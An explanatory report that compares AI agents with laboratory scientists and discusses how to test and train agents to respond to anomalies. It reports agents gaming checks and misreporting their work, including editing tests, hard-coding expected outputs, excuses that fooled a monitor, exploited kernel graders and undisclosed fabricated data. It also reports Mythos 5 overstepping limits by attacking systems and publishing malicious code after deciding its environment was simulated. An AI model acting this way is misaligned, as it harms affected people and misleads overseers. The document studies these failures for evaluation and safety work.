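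Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of three of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, but could not identify a single root cause of the bias.

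Like many of the biologists Dunbar recorded, Anthropic first blamed the set-up and later changed its theory of how the models reason. As in the worm experiment, both explanations were partly right. It remains unclear what Mythos 5 believed, because its answers to follow-up questions contradicted one another and Anthropic's attempts to read its internal state found only weak signs of unspoken doubt.

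### When a task and its tests conflict

A false premise can also be an ordinary mistake in a test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. In one task, the right answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The instructions told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

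On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected answer was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong answer, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that detected the test and returned whatever it required.

A biologist who suspected that an instrument was faulty would try to repair it or report the fault, but these agents adjusted their work until the instrument gave a good reading. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified an incorrect program by saying it was for "backward compatibility", or keeping older software working. A second model that was checking for cheating accepted the excuse.

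Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor in a similar way. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation may adopt the agent's false premise.

Agents often cheated less when they had a practical way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* instructed agents to stop at a flawed test, but its software made them try again after each failure. When agents could instead end the task by flagging it for a human, the cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models could therefore detect that something was wrong in many of the cases where they would otherwise have cheated.

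The lack of an exit also contributed to the cybersecurity incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outside system. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from different points, with a working exit and a promise of no penalty. In replays from the point where the model found its target offline, it always quit within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This suggests that an exit helps most before a model starts looking for reasons to continue.

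The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, but at least some later models have the same problem. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software projects. It also proposes checking the task before the agent starts. A separate agent, which cannot see the tests, translates the written description into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can then prove that the description and the tests conflict. In one set of cases, the system reported nine conflicts and proved eight. The proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate, but like a known standard in a laboratory, the check can reveal a fault before anyone has a result they want to keep.

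The newest models differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran 25 scenarios five times each. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, which would be one run in 125, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. These scenarios also include damage to other people's work, so the rates are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*.

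### A speedup that was too good to be true

People can trust a faulty grader too. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups, and one found that some kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) compares this to marking one's own homework.

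Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark that Sakana used, describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass. If the evaluation code reads the answer from memory that still holds an earlier correct result, the empty kernel appears to have produced that result very quickly.

Sakana apologised and rebuilt its evaluation. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times across 200 benchmark tasks. Excluding tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

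The system used evolutionary search, which generates many programs and keeps the ones that score best. This also favors programs that exploit errors in the scoring. A flaw that only one program in a thousand exploits will barely affect the average score of a random sample, but that program may well get the highest score in the search. An extraordinary score from a long search is therefore stronger evidence of a faulty grader than the same score from a single attempt.

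Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, says that Sakana had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier run and had thrown out the affected results. That discovery was a reason to suspect the whole evaluation. The fast kernels were also the result Sakana hoped for, and the biologists likewise gave little scrutiny to results they expected. As a simple control, Sakana could have submitted an empty kernel and confirmed that it failed.

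The evaluation group METR was more cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the estimate rose about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, when runs with cheating were counted as successes. METR concluded that none of its figures for the model was a robust measurement.

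### Why general suspicion is no cure

Suspecting the method first would have identified the real problem in each of these cases, which were a misconfigured exercise, an altered test and a faulty evaluation. Biologists usually start from a theory, and they can keep it by blaming the method. An AI agent often also assumes that the method is sound, so if it defends its assumptions, it may explain away a fault it should report.

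This doesn't mean that agents should simply be more suspicious. Mythos 5 already doubted that the websites and companies it encountered were real. Anthropic later simulated the incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs. In about three-quarters of those, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

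Anthropic suggests that training may encourage models to conclude that they are in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards "simulated" because that has usually been right. The habit becomes dangerous outside training, much as a scientist with a reliable method goes wrong by blaming the method first.

Wrongly believing that a simulation is real also causes problems, because the agent may abandon a legitimate exercise and its testers then learn less about what it can do. Agents that look for faults also find some that do not exist. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks to test whether programs met a written specification. None wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and some checks raised false alarms because they were stricter than the specification. People who receive too many false alarms may start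 to ignore alarms.

The two errors can differ greatly in cost, and the decision to stop should reflect that. Let p be the probability that the situation is real, H the harm from continuing if it is, and C the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is better when pH > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the loss from a needless stop, the agent should stop once p exceeds about 1%. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping. It continued because the target was probably simulated, but by this rule even a 2% chance that the target was real was too high.

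Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore cannot show how they would behave if they wrongly concluded that a real system was simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have learned better behaviour in training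 or recognised that they were being evaluated.

An agent can sometimes act without settling whether its surroundings are real. At five points in the original incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those steps was itself harmful, but the model never checked whether its later actions would be acceptable in both cases. That check would have ruled out publishing a malicious package in a public repository, but not attacking the exercise's named target.

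## How to test whether an AI system recognises anomalies

Anthropic learned how its models handle a false premise because a configuration error introduced one. A tester can also plant anomalies on purpose and count how many an agent misses.

### What to plant

The laboratory studies suggest four things to vary.

| What varies | Laboratory finding that makes it important |
|---|---|
| Whether the anomaly is a real effect or an artifact | Scientists ended up explaining a third of the contrary results they followed up by theory. The rest disappeared or still looked like faults in the method |
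| Whether it contradicts a core or an auxiliary assumption | In Dunbar's account, scientists attended to anomalies that contradicted a core hypothesis at any stage |
| Whether it appears early or late in the project | Scientists ignored contradictions of auxiliary hypotheses early on but attended to them later |
| Whether it recurs when the agent repeats the experiment | Of 84 results that recurred, scientists still put 33 down to the method |

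Here, the core or auxiliary assumption is the one the result appears to contradict, whatever the true cause. For example, a broken thermometer can make a sound core theory look false. Combining the four gives 16 kinds of anomaly. Some sound odd but do occur, such as a real effect that fails to recur because it depends on one batch of material.

Some runs should contain no anomaly, because otherwise an agent that always reports a problem would get a perfect score. The most useful of these runs look suspicious for innocent reasons. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a test for DREAMS, an agent system that screens porous crystals for uses such as carbon capture. They took batches of 200 crystal files that software tools had already checked, and altered some of the tools' results so that faulty structures passed or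 sound ones failed. They left 15 other batches unaltered, including some with crystals that really do lack hydrogen atoms, which can look like an error.

DREAMS achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.92, which is the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered batches. A simpler agent with the same tools scored 0.82. A language model without tools missed almost all the faults. The main weakness of a fixed rule was that it reran the checks on many batches that had nothing wrong with them, which a test using only altered batches would not have shown.

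The agent must also have some way to discover each anomaly. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found that an automatic check on the form of tool results caught 46% of the corrupted content injected into agents' runs, with no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. But catching a plausible but wrong value requires an outside reference. In a scenario from *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool returned a population figure from a 2011 census. Three agents presented it as current, while two noticed the year and supplied a 2024 figure.

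Testers can check in advance that a test item is solvable and requires reasoning. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) does this for simulated investigations by running scripted programs on 64 trial versions of each difficulty level. A program that tracks every hypothesis consistent with the evidence must solve at least 75% of these versions. The best program that skips the reasoning may solve at most 25%, and programs that use particular shortcuts may solve at most 35%.

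An anomaly can also be something that fails to happen. *Agon* (2026) describes a robot-control program that never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, although the log recorded each one as a normal completion. An agent that looks only for strange values would miss this failure.

### One test item from start to finish

Suppose an agent runs a simulated laboratory and has to find the dose of a compound that halves the speed of an enzyme. The core assumption, given in the task description, is that the compound inhibits the enzyme. The agent can run 15 plates, which are trays of small wells that each hold one reaction. The first 11 plates give the expected results. The instructions for plate 12 specify much lower doses, and at the lowest dose the reaction runs 20% faster than with no compound.

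The tester prepares two versions that produce identical data up to this point. In the real-effect version, the compound has a second binding site that speeds up the enzyme at low doses. In the artifact version, the compound only inhibits, but from plate 12 onward a faulty heater warms the edge of the plate that holds the lowest dose. In a third version, with no anomaly, the lowest dose has almost no effect.

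If the agent repeats plate 12 with the same layout, the speed-up recurs in both anomalous versions. If it moves the lowest dose to the middle of the plate, a real effect should move with the dose, and an artifact should stay at the edge. The tester scores five steps.

| Step | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Notes that the lowest dose sped up the reaction and that this is unexpected | Lists the speed in a table and calls the results consistent with inhibition |
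| Explained | Names causes that would produce a speed-up, such as activation or uneven heating | Writes "experimental variability" |
| Followed up | Moves the lowest dose to other wells | Repeats the plate with the same layout |
| Belief changed | Adjusts its stated probability by about the right amount | Leaves it unchanged, or changes it after an uninformative repeat |
| Reported | Describes the speed-up and its likely cause in the conclusion | Gives only the dose that halves the speed |

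Because the tester built the simulation, they can calculate how much the agent's belief should change. Suppose the agent initially gives a 20% chance that the speed-up is real. With random variation, a real effect visibly follows the dose in 90% of runs, and an artifact appears to do so in 5%. If the speed-up follows the dose, the odds that it is real rise 18-fold, from 1:4 to 4.5:1, or a probability of 82%. If the agent instead repeats the experiment with the same layout and sees the speed-up again, the probability should stay at 20%, because a real effect and an artifact were equally likely to recur.

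A single overall score doesn't show which steps an agent fails. An agent that passes each of five steps 80% of the time, given that it passed the previous one, completes all five in 33% of runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33). An agent that misses two-thirds of anomalies but handles the rest perfectly also completes 33%, but it only needs to get better at noticing anomalies, while the first agent needs to improve at every step.

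Agents often fail to act on problems they have recognised. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks based on published papers. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work, then reported its conclusion without revising it. Fei and colleagues consider this classification less certain than others because it depends on judging the agent's reasoning. They planted no flaws for the agents to find, so the figure doesn't show how many problems the agents overlooked.

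When an agent never mentions an anomaly, the tester can copy the conversation after the final report and ask in the copy whether anything looked unusual. If the agent then describes the anomaly, it could see it but either did not look or did not think it worth mentioning. The question is a hint, so the answer should not count towards the original score.

A test of the reporting step is fair only if the agent is allowed to report failure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models were given tasks with empty or insufficient data. The models made up data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when the instructions forbade reporting failure, compared with 3.2% when they could report it.

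### Better judgment or a lower threshold?

An agent can catch more real effects simply by calling more anomalies real. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an agent can tell real effects from spurious ones and how readily it calls an anomaly real.

In the following invented example, a tester plants 200 anomalies, of which 40 are real effects and 160 are artifacts. Two agents investigate all of them and flag the ones they judge to be real.

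| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects flagged (hit rate) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Artifacts flagged (false-alarm rate) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Flags that are right | 30 of 54 (56%) | 38 of 134 (28%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity measures how well an agent tells real effects from artifacts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.15) = −1.04. Agent A's sensitivity is therefore 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.71, and agent B's is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. An agent that guesses scores zero, however often it says yes.

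Agent B catches more real effects but discriminates less well. If agent A lowered its threshold until it also flagged 38 real effects, it would flag about 76 artifacts, compared with agent B's 96. (This assumes that the evidence for real effects and for artifacts follows bell curves of equal width.)

Which agent is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, the share of anomalies that are real. Agent B catches eight more real effects but raises 72 more false alarms, so it is more useful only if missing one real effect does more harm than nine false alarms. For other base rates, the break-even number of false alarms is 2.25 times the ratio of artifacts to real effects. The 2.25 is the difference between the agents' false-alarm rates divided by the difference between their hit rates.

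| Share of anomalies that are real | A's flags that are right | B's flags that are right | B is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 8% | 43 false alarms |
| 20% | 56% | 28% | 9 false alarms |
| 33% | 71% | 44% | 4.5 false alarms |
| 50% | 83% | 61% | 2.25 false alarms |

Suppose a missed effect is five times as bad as a false alarm. Agent A is better when 20% of anomalies are real, but agent B is better when 33% are, which is roughly the share of followed-up results that were real in the 2004 laboratory study. Because the ranking depends on the base rate, a tester should publish both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so that readers can apply their own base rate and their own weighting of the two errors.

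Even 200 anomalies are too few to establish that agent A has the higher sensitivity. The difference is 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.43 if the two agents' errors are independent. The tester would need about 1,400 anomalies for a difference of this size to reach conventional statistical significance. But the gap between false-alarm rates of 15% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance.

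### What existing benchmarks measure

In most discovery benchmarks, the agent is told that there is something to discover and is then scored on its answer. NewtonBench, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its designers altered familiar laws, and the agent chooses experiments and submits an equation. The main criterion for passing is that the equation is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law. According to Lorup, reasoning models recovered 70–100% of the laws at the easiest setting, but only two exceeded 6% at the hardest. Those scores come from the benchmark's original evaluation, so newer models may do better.

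NewtonBench gives a wrong equation the same score whether it came from faulty reasoning or a typing error, so the score does not show what went wrong. When Yu and colleagues sorted a small model's failures on the benchmark, the most common problem was claims that the agent's own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its belief but kept the belief anyway.

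DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world from 2024, has agents carry out whole investigations on eight topics. It scores whether they complete the task, take relevant actions and find the explanation, but not how they respond to an unexpected result. Nobody appears to have published DiscoveryWorld scores for the leading models of late 2026.

On Lorup's own benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol recently solved 85% of a sample from the harder tier. On investigations with eight or more stages, where later answers depend on earlier ones, it solved 8 of 14, while the scripted program solved 13. The limit on reasoning length also matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 problems at its default effort with a tight limit, and 57 at maximum effort with a much looser one. A low score on an anomaly test could likewise reflect a tight reasoning limit rather than poor judgment.

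*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to scoring separate steps. Its benchmark, SDABench, covers six kinds of data analysis, from describing a sample to explaining a mechanism. GPT-5.4 scored highest of 15 models on open-ended questions, at 58.3%. For wrong answers, the researchers also labelled the first error as one of scope, variables, method, relationships between variables, or conclusion. Stronger models made fewer errors in the early stages, so their remaining errors were mostly in later ones. But SDABench contains no planted anomalies, and labelling only the first error doesn't show what a model did afterwards. A model that chose the wrong method and then ignored a result that exposed the mistake would get a single label.

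Other researchers have planted false results. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) has agents work through simulated versions of 30 neuroscience papers, and the software sometimes returns a plausible result that contradicts the paper. An agent passes if it immediately asks to repeat the study. When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether they were valid, many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During a full investigation, the share of false results that led to a repeat was sometimes even lower. Cui concludes that long investigations weaken critical judgment.

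The two figures are not comparable, though. The agents almost never repeated a study after a genuine result, so they may have set a high threshold for repeating one. Suppose an agent repeats 30% of false results and 2% of genuine ones. Its hit rate is below 50%, but its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5, well above the 0 expected from guessing. The models all date from 2025, and they could check a result only by repeating the study.

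*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents investigate an anomaly without being told to look for one. Its framework, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen scenes each have one altered physical law, and a fifteenth is normal. A discovery counts only if the report states the altered law correctly and the agent's experiments support every claim in it.

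GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none. Astra's claims were almost always well supported, but often incomplete. For example, it established that two red balls attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. A single discovery score would not distinguish Opus 5 from models that never found a law.

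LongChang's traces also show agents noticing an anomaly without investigating it. In one scene, a red ball started moving while the agent was holding a blue one. Astra postponed its planned test and worked out that any push paused a hidden force on the red ball. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its plan. In the normal scene, judges rejected 13 of 36 reports, either for claiming a law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary physics without enough support. All three of Astra's reports passed.

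*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the paired design of the enzyme example. Agents carry out industrial quality analyses in which each stage depends on an earlier check. For instance, a measuring gauge has to be precise enough for an analysis of its readings to mean anything. The agent should continue in the version of the data where the gauge passes, and stop or take a different route in the version where it fails.

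Across 13 models, agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should not have. In 272 of the decisions where they should not have continued, agents computed and reported the warning value correctly, but they still chose wrongly in 201 of those cases.

Telling agents that a justified stop counts as completing the task raised Astra's accuracy on decisions not to continue from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. In a follow-up with 16 pairs, Astra got both versions right in an average of 2.3 pairs without this permission and 10.0 with it, which suggests that it became better at judging when to stop and not just readier to stop. Most models improved much less, and 12 of the 13 stayed below 50% on decisions not to continue.

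| Benchmark | What is unexpected | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryWorld | Unfamiliar phenomena | Completion, relevant actions, explanation |
| NewtonBench | Altered physical laws | Final equation |
| Openhagen Worlds | A hidden system | Committed answers |
| SDABench | Nothing planted | Final answer and the stage of the first error |
| InquiTree | False results | Immediate repeat, final conclusions |
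| LongChang | Altered physical laws, plus a normal scene | Correct law, supporting evidence |
| DMAIC-Bench | Failed checks, paired with passed ones | Diagnostic value, next action and, for a sample, the report |

None of these benchmarks scores how much an agent's belief changed or systematically compares anomalies that contradict core assumptions with those that contradict auxiliary ones.

### Threats to validity and how to reduce them

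An agent may recognise an anomaly from memory. Renaming the variables in famous episodes lowered one model's scores, as described earlier, and Shi and colleagues suspect that familiar variable names inflated some scores on their real datasets. In Cui's study, every model but one did worse on papers published after its training data ended, although the newer papers may have been harder. Test designers can address this by generating new systems and keeping the test versions private, as Lorup does. But if nothing about a system is familiar, the agent has no basis for expecting a particular result. The enzyme item therefore includes 11 normal plates, which the agent sees first.

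The instructions can also reveal the anomaly. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the physical laws might be altered and added a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. InquiTree gives a subtler hint after every result by offering the option to repeat the study if the outcome seems unreliable. A tester should set an ordinary task that does not mention surprises, and separately run a version with a hint. The difference between the two results shows how much the hint helps the agent.

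An agent that suspects a test may be unusually careful, which makes its score a poor measure of its ordinary work. To reduce suspicion, the tester can use mundane faults, insert them into real data as Chen and colleagues did, and keep them rare. If only one run in 20 contains an anomaly, though, the tester needs 4,000 runs to collect 200. Asking the agent afterwards whether it suspected a test helps only a little, since its answer may not match what it believed during the run. The most realistic option is to plant an occasional fault in the agent's everyday work and make someone responsible for removing it before anyone relies on the result.

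A language model that grades the runs may miss the same things as the agent. Grading is especially unreliable when nobody knows where the mistake is. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that three models from different families all agreed in only 3 of 57 runs on the step at which the run went wrong. Two people agreed on the exact step in 15 of 30 runs.

Planting an anomaly makes grading much easier because the grader can be told what to look for. In *AgentCheck*, a model and two people judged whether agents had detected planted faults. The model's agreement with each person, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.78 and 0.72, close to the 0.75 between the two people. Giving the grader access to the agent's files may also help. Fei and colleagues' judge, which could read the files and run code, reached a kappa of 0.75 with human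 experts, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript. The judge also followed a more detailed procedure, so access to the files may not account for the whole difference.

A program can grade some steps from the log, such as whether the agent moved the lowest dose to other wells. For steps that need judgment, the tester can use graders from more than one developer and have people review a sample. LongChang's judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the only model to make discoveries also came from OpenAI. A second judge from another developer would help to rule out bias, though this overlap does not prove any and another OpenAI model scored zero.

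The answer key can also be incomplete. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes agents that reported errors in their operator's set-up, including a checking program that crashed and two identical benchmark files. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 15 agent benchmarks and found that the share of examined runs with a flaw that could affect the score ranged from zero to 67%. If an agent reports a fault that the tester did not plant, a person should therefore investigate it before counting it as a false alarm.

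Scoring only the final answer rewards agents that reach the right conclusion by unsound methods. An agent that exploits leaked test answers gets the same leaderboard score as one that reasoned correctly (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026). Reading the final paper is not enough either. *Into the Unknown* cites an earlier benchmark in which roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks ended with fabricated or invalid results. The grader in *Into the Unknown* compared the papers with the agents' files, and according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), only 21 of 135 submissions met every criterion for research integrity.

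Tests should score the agent's trace and files as well as its conclusion, but scoring the trace alone can be too harsh. Experts reviewed 32 of the DMAIC-Bench cases where an agent had run an analysis it should have skipped. In 17, the agent's report relied on the invalid result. In the other 15, the agent left the result out or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

### Where the comparison with laboratories is weak

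Repeating an experiment can take a biologist weeks, so choosing to do it shows that the biologist takes the result seriously. An agent can often rerun an analysis in seconds, so a repeat is weak evidence that it suspects anything. The test should therefore give credit for follow-up only if the new experiment could distinguish between explanations. Limiting the number of experiments, as the 15 plates do, can make a repeat somewhat stronger evidence, but a limit matters only if agents reach it. When Yang and colleagues raised their limit from 100 turns to 500, Astra still stopped after about 40 and made no more discoveries.

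Faulty software also usually gives the same wrong answer when it is rerun with the same data and settings, so repeating the run does not help to tell a fault from a real effect. Rewriting the analysis independently, or running the existing code on data with a known answer, would be far more informative. An agent that treats getting the same result again as confirmation is applying a laboratory habit where it does not work.

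Agents that control real instruments can get different results from the same action. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) reports on agents that operated a microscope whose sharp metal tip needs frequent reconditioning. Reconditioning the tip sometimes improved the image and sometimes made it worse, and people had to step in mainly when something unexpected happened. A test built entirely from simulations with repeatable faults would not show how an agent copes with such unpredictability.

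The base rates from the 2004 laboratory study may not apply to agents either. Mature software might produce few anomalies, most of them real, while hastily written software might produce hundreds of artifacts. An agent whose threshold suits the test could flag far too many or too few anomalies elsewhere. Before relying on its flags, users should investigate the causes of a sample of anomalies from their own work and estimate how many are real.

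## How to train AI systems to respond well to anomalies

A tester who can score how an agent handles a planted anomaly can also use that score to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Depending on what the program rewards, the agent may learn to investigate anomalies, to ignore them, or to perform the steps of an investigation without trying to find the cause.

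### Rewarding the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check. An anomaly affects this reward only if it changes the answer. In the enzyme example, an agent that reports the dose that halves the enzyme's speed earns the full reward, even if it never asks why a very low dose speeds the enzyme up. Suppose investigating anomalies uses enough plates to lower the chance of finishing by five percentage points, and an anomaly changes the right answer in only 3% of tasks. An agent then earns more reward on average by ignoring every anomaly.

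*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found a similar effect with unanswerable questions. The researchers trained four small open-weight models on about 40,000 solvable competition maths problems. Afterwards, each model gave an answer to at least 98% of the unanswerable problems in their test. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction, and rewarded the reply "I don't know". With this change, the three larger models declined 73–90% of the unanswerable problems, but the smallest declined only 1%. Accuracy on ordinary maths fell by five points or less on four of five test sets, and by up to ten on the fifth.

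Planting such problems reliably is hard. A language model wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers found that only 87% of a sample were correct. The other 13% rewarded the wrong response.

Rewarding a model for its answers can also make it worse at recognising when an assumption fails. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents matched problems in atmospheric science. A standard formula holds in one version, and a single changed condition makes it fail in the other. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to small increases in its concentration, but extending that straight line to a doubling gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71.

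The researchers asked models whether the standard formula applied, and measured

discrimination = share of failures flagged − share of valid uses flagged.

When two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were trained with a reward for correct answers only, their discrimination fell by about 10 and 15 points on the kinds of problem they learned to solve. This may be partly harmless, because the more general formula for carbon dioxide also works for small increases, so a model that always uses it doesn't need to know when the shortcut fails. But on kinds of problem outside the training set, the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that matched the failed formula rose from 31% to about 51%.

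These models are far less capable than leading models that reason before answering, which solved 97–99% of a related set of problems. The finding is still relevant to the leading models because it concerns what the reward encourages.

Reinforcement learning also has little to work with if a model never produces the right explanation. In this study, each update compared eight attempts at a problem. If all eight fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. When a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

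1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

This is 57% if the model succeeds one time in ten, but only 4% if it succeeds one time in 200. Training fixed only three of the 19 physical relationships that the models never got right in 64 attempts per problem. Ran and colleagues randomly assigned one to four worked examples to some difficult relationships before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B learned 16 of the 26 relationships with examples and none of the eight without. An agent that never proposes a certain kind of reframing may likewise need to see examples of it before a reward can strengthen that behavior.

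### Rewarding surprise

An obvious alternative is to reward agents for finding anomalies. Bayesian surprise measures how far a piece of evidence moves a belief, usually with a distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a claim that is either true or false, with probability p before the evidence and q after it,

surprise = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

If a result raises a belief from 0.1 to 0.6, the surprise is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9), or about 0.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.02 nats.

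Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a research system around this measure at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The user supplies a dataset but no question. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a hypothesis, and ask a language model several times whether it is true. The share of "true" answers gives the initial belief.
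2. Write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data.
3. Show the model the result and ask again, adding the new answers to the old ones.
4. Count the result as a surprise if the average belief has crossed 50%.
5. Choose where to look next, favouring lines of inquiry that have produced surprises but also trying neglected ones.

The system uses surprise to guide its search, not to retrain the model. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprising findings than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of its findings were surprising. They agreed on 11% when the system based its search on directly asking the model whether a finding was surprising.

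A finding can surprise an expert and still be wrong. *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (Ai2, September 2026) describes how ten groups of students used the AI tool AutoDiscovery and had to decide whether each surprising result was a discovery, a coincidence or a problem with the data. One group gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. When given real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads. The students attributed the poor results to the use of simulated data, though the two datasets may have differed in other ways.

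The original system also judged every hypothesis against its initial beliefs, without updating them on what it had already found. If a search has shown that a treatment works in men, in women and in most age groups, it should hardly be surprising that it works in the remaining age group. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues asked experts to review hypotheses that the system had counted as surprising (*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The experts judged that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

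The researchers corrected the measure by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its initial belief. This cut the number of surprises by a net 37.5%, as 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Using the corrected measure as the reward did not change how many real surprises the search found. That number rose, by 31%, only when the system also discarded near-duplicates, prioritized hypotheses unlike those it had tested, and skipped any hypothesis for which earlier results had already moved the model's belief by more than 0.2.

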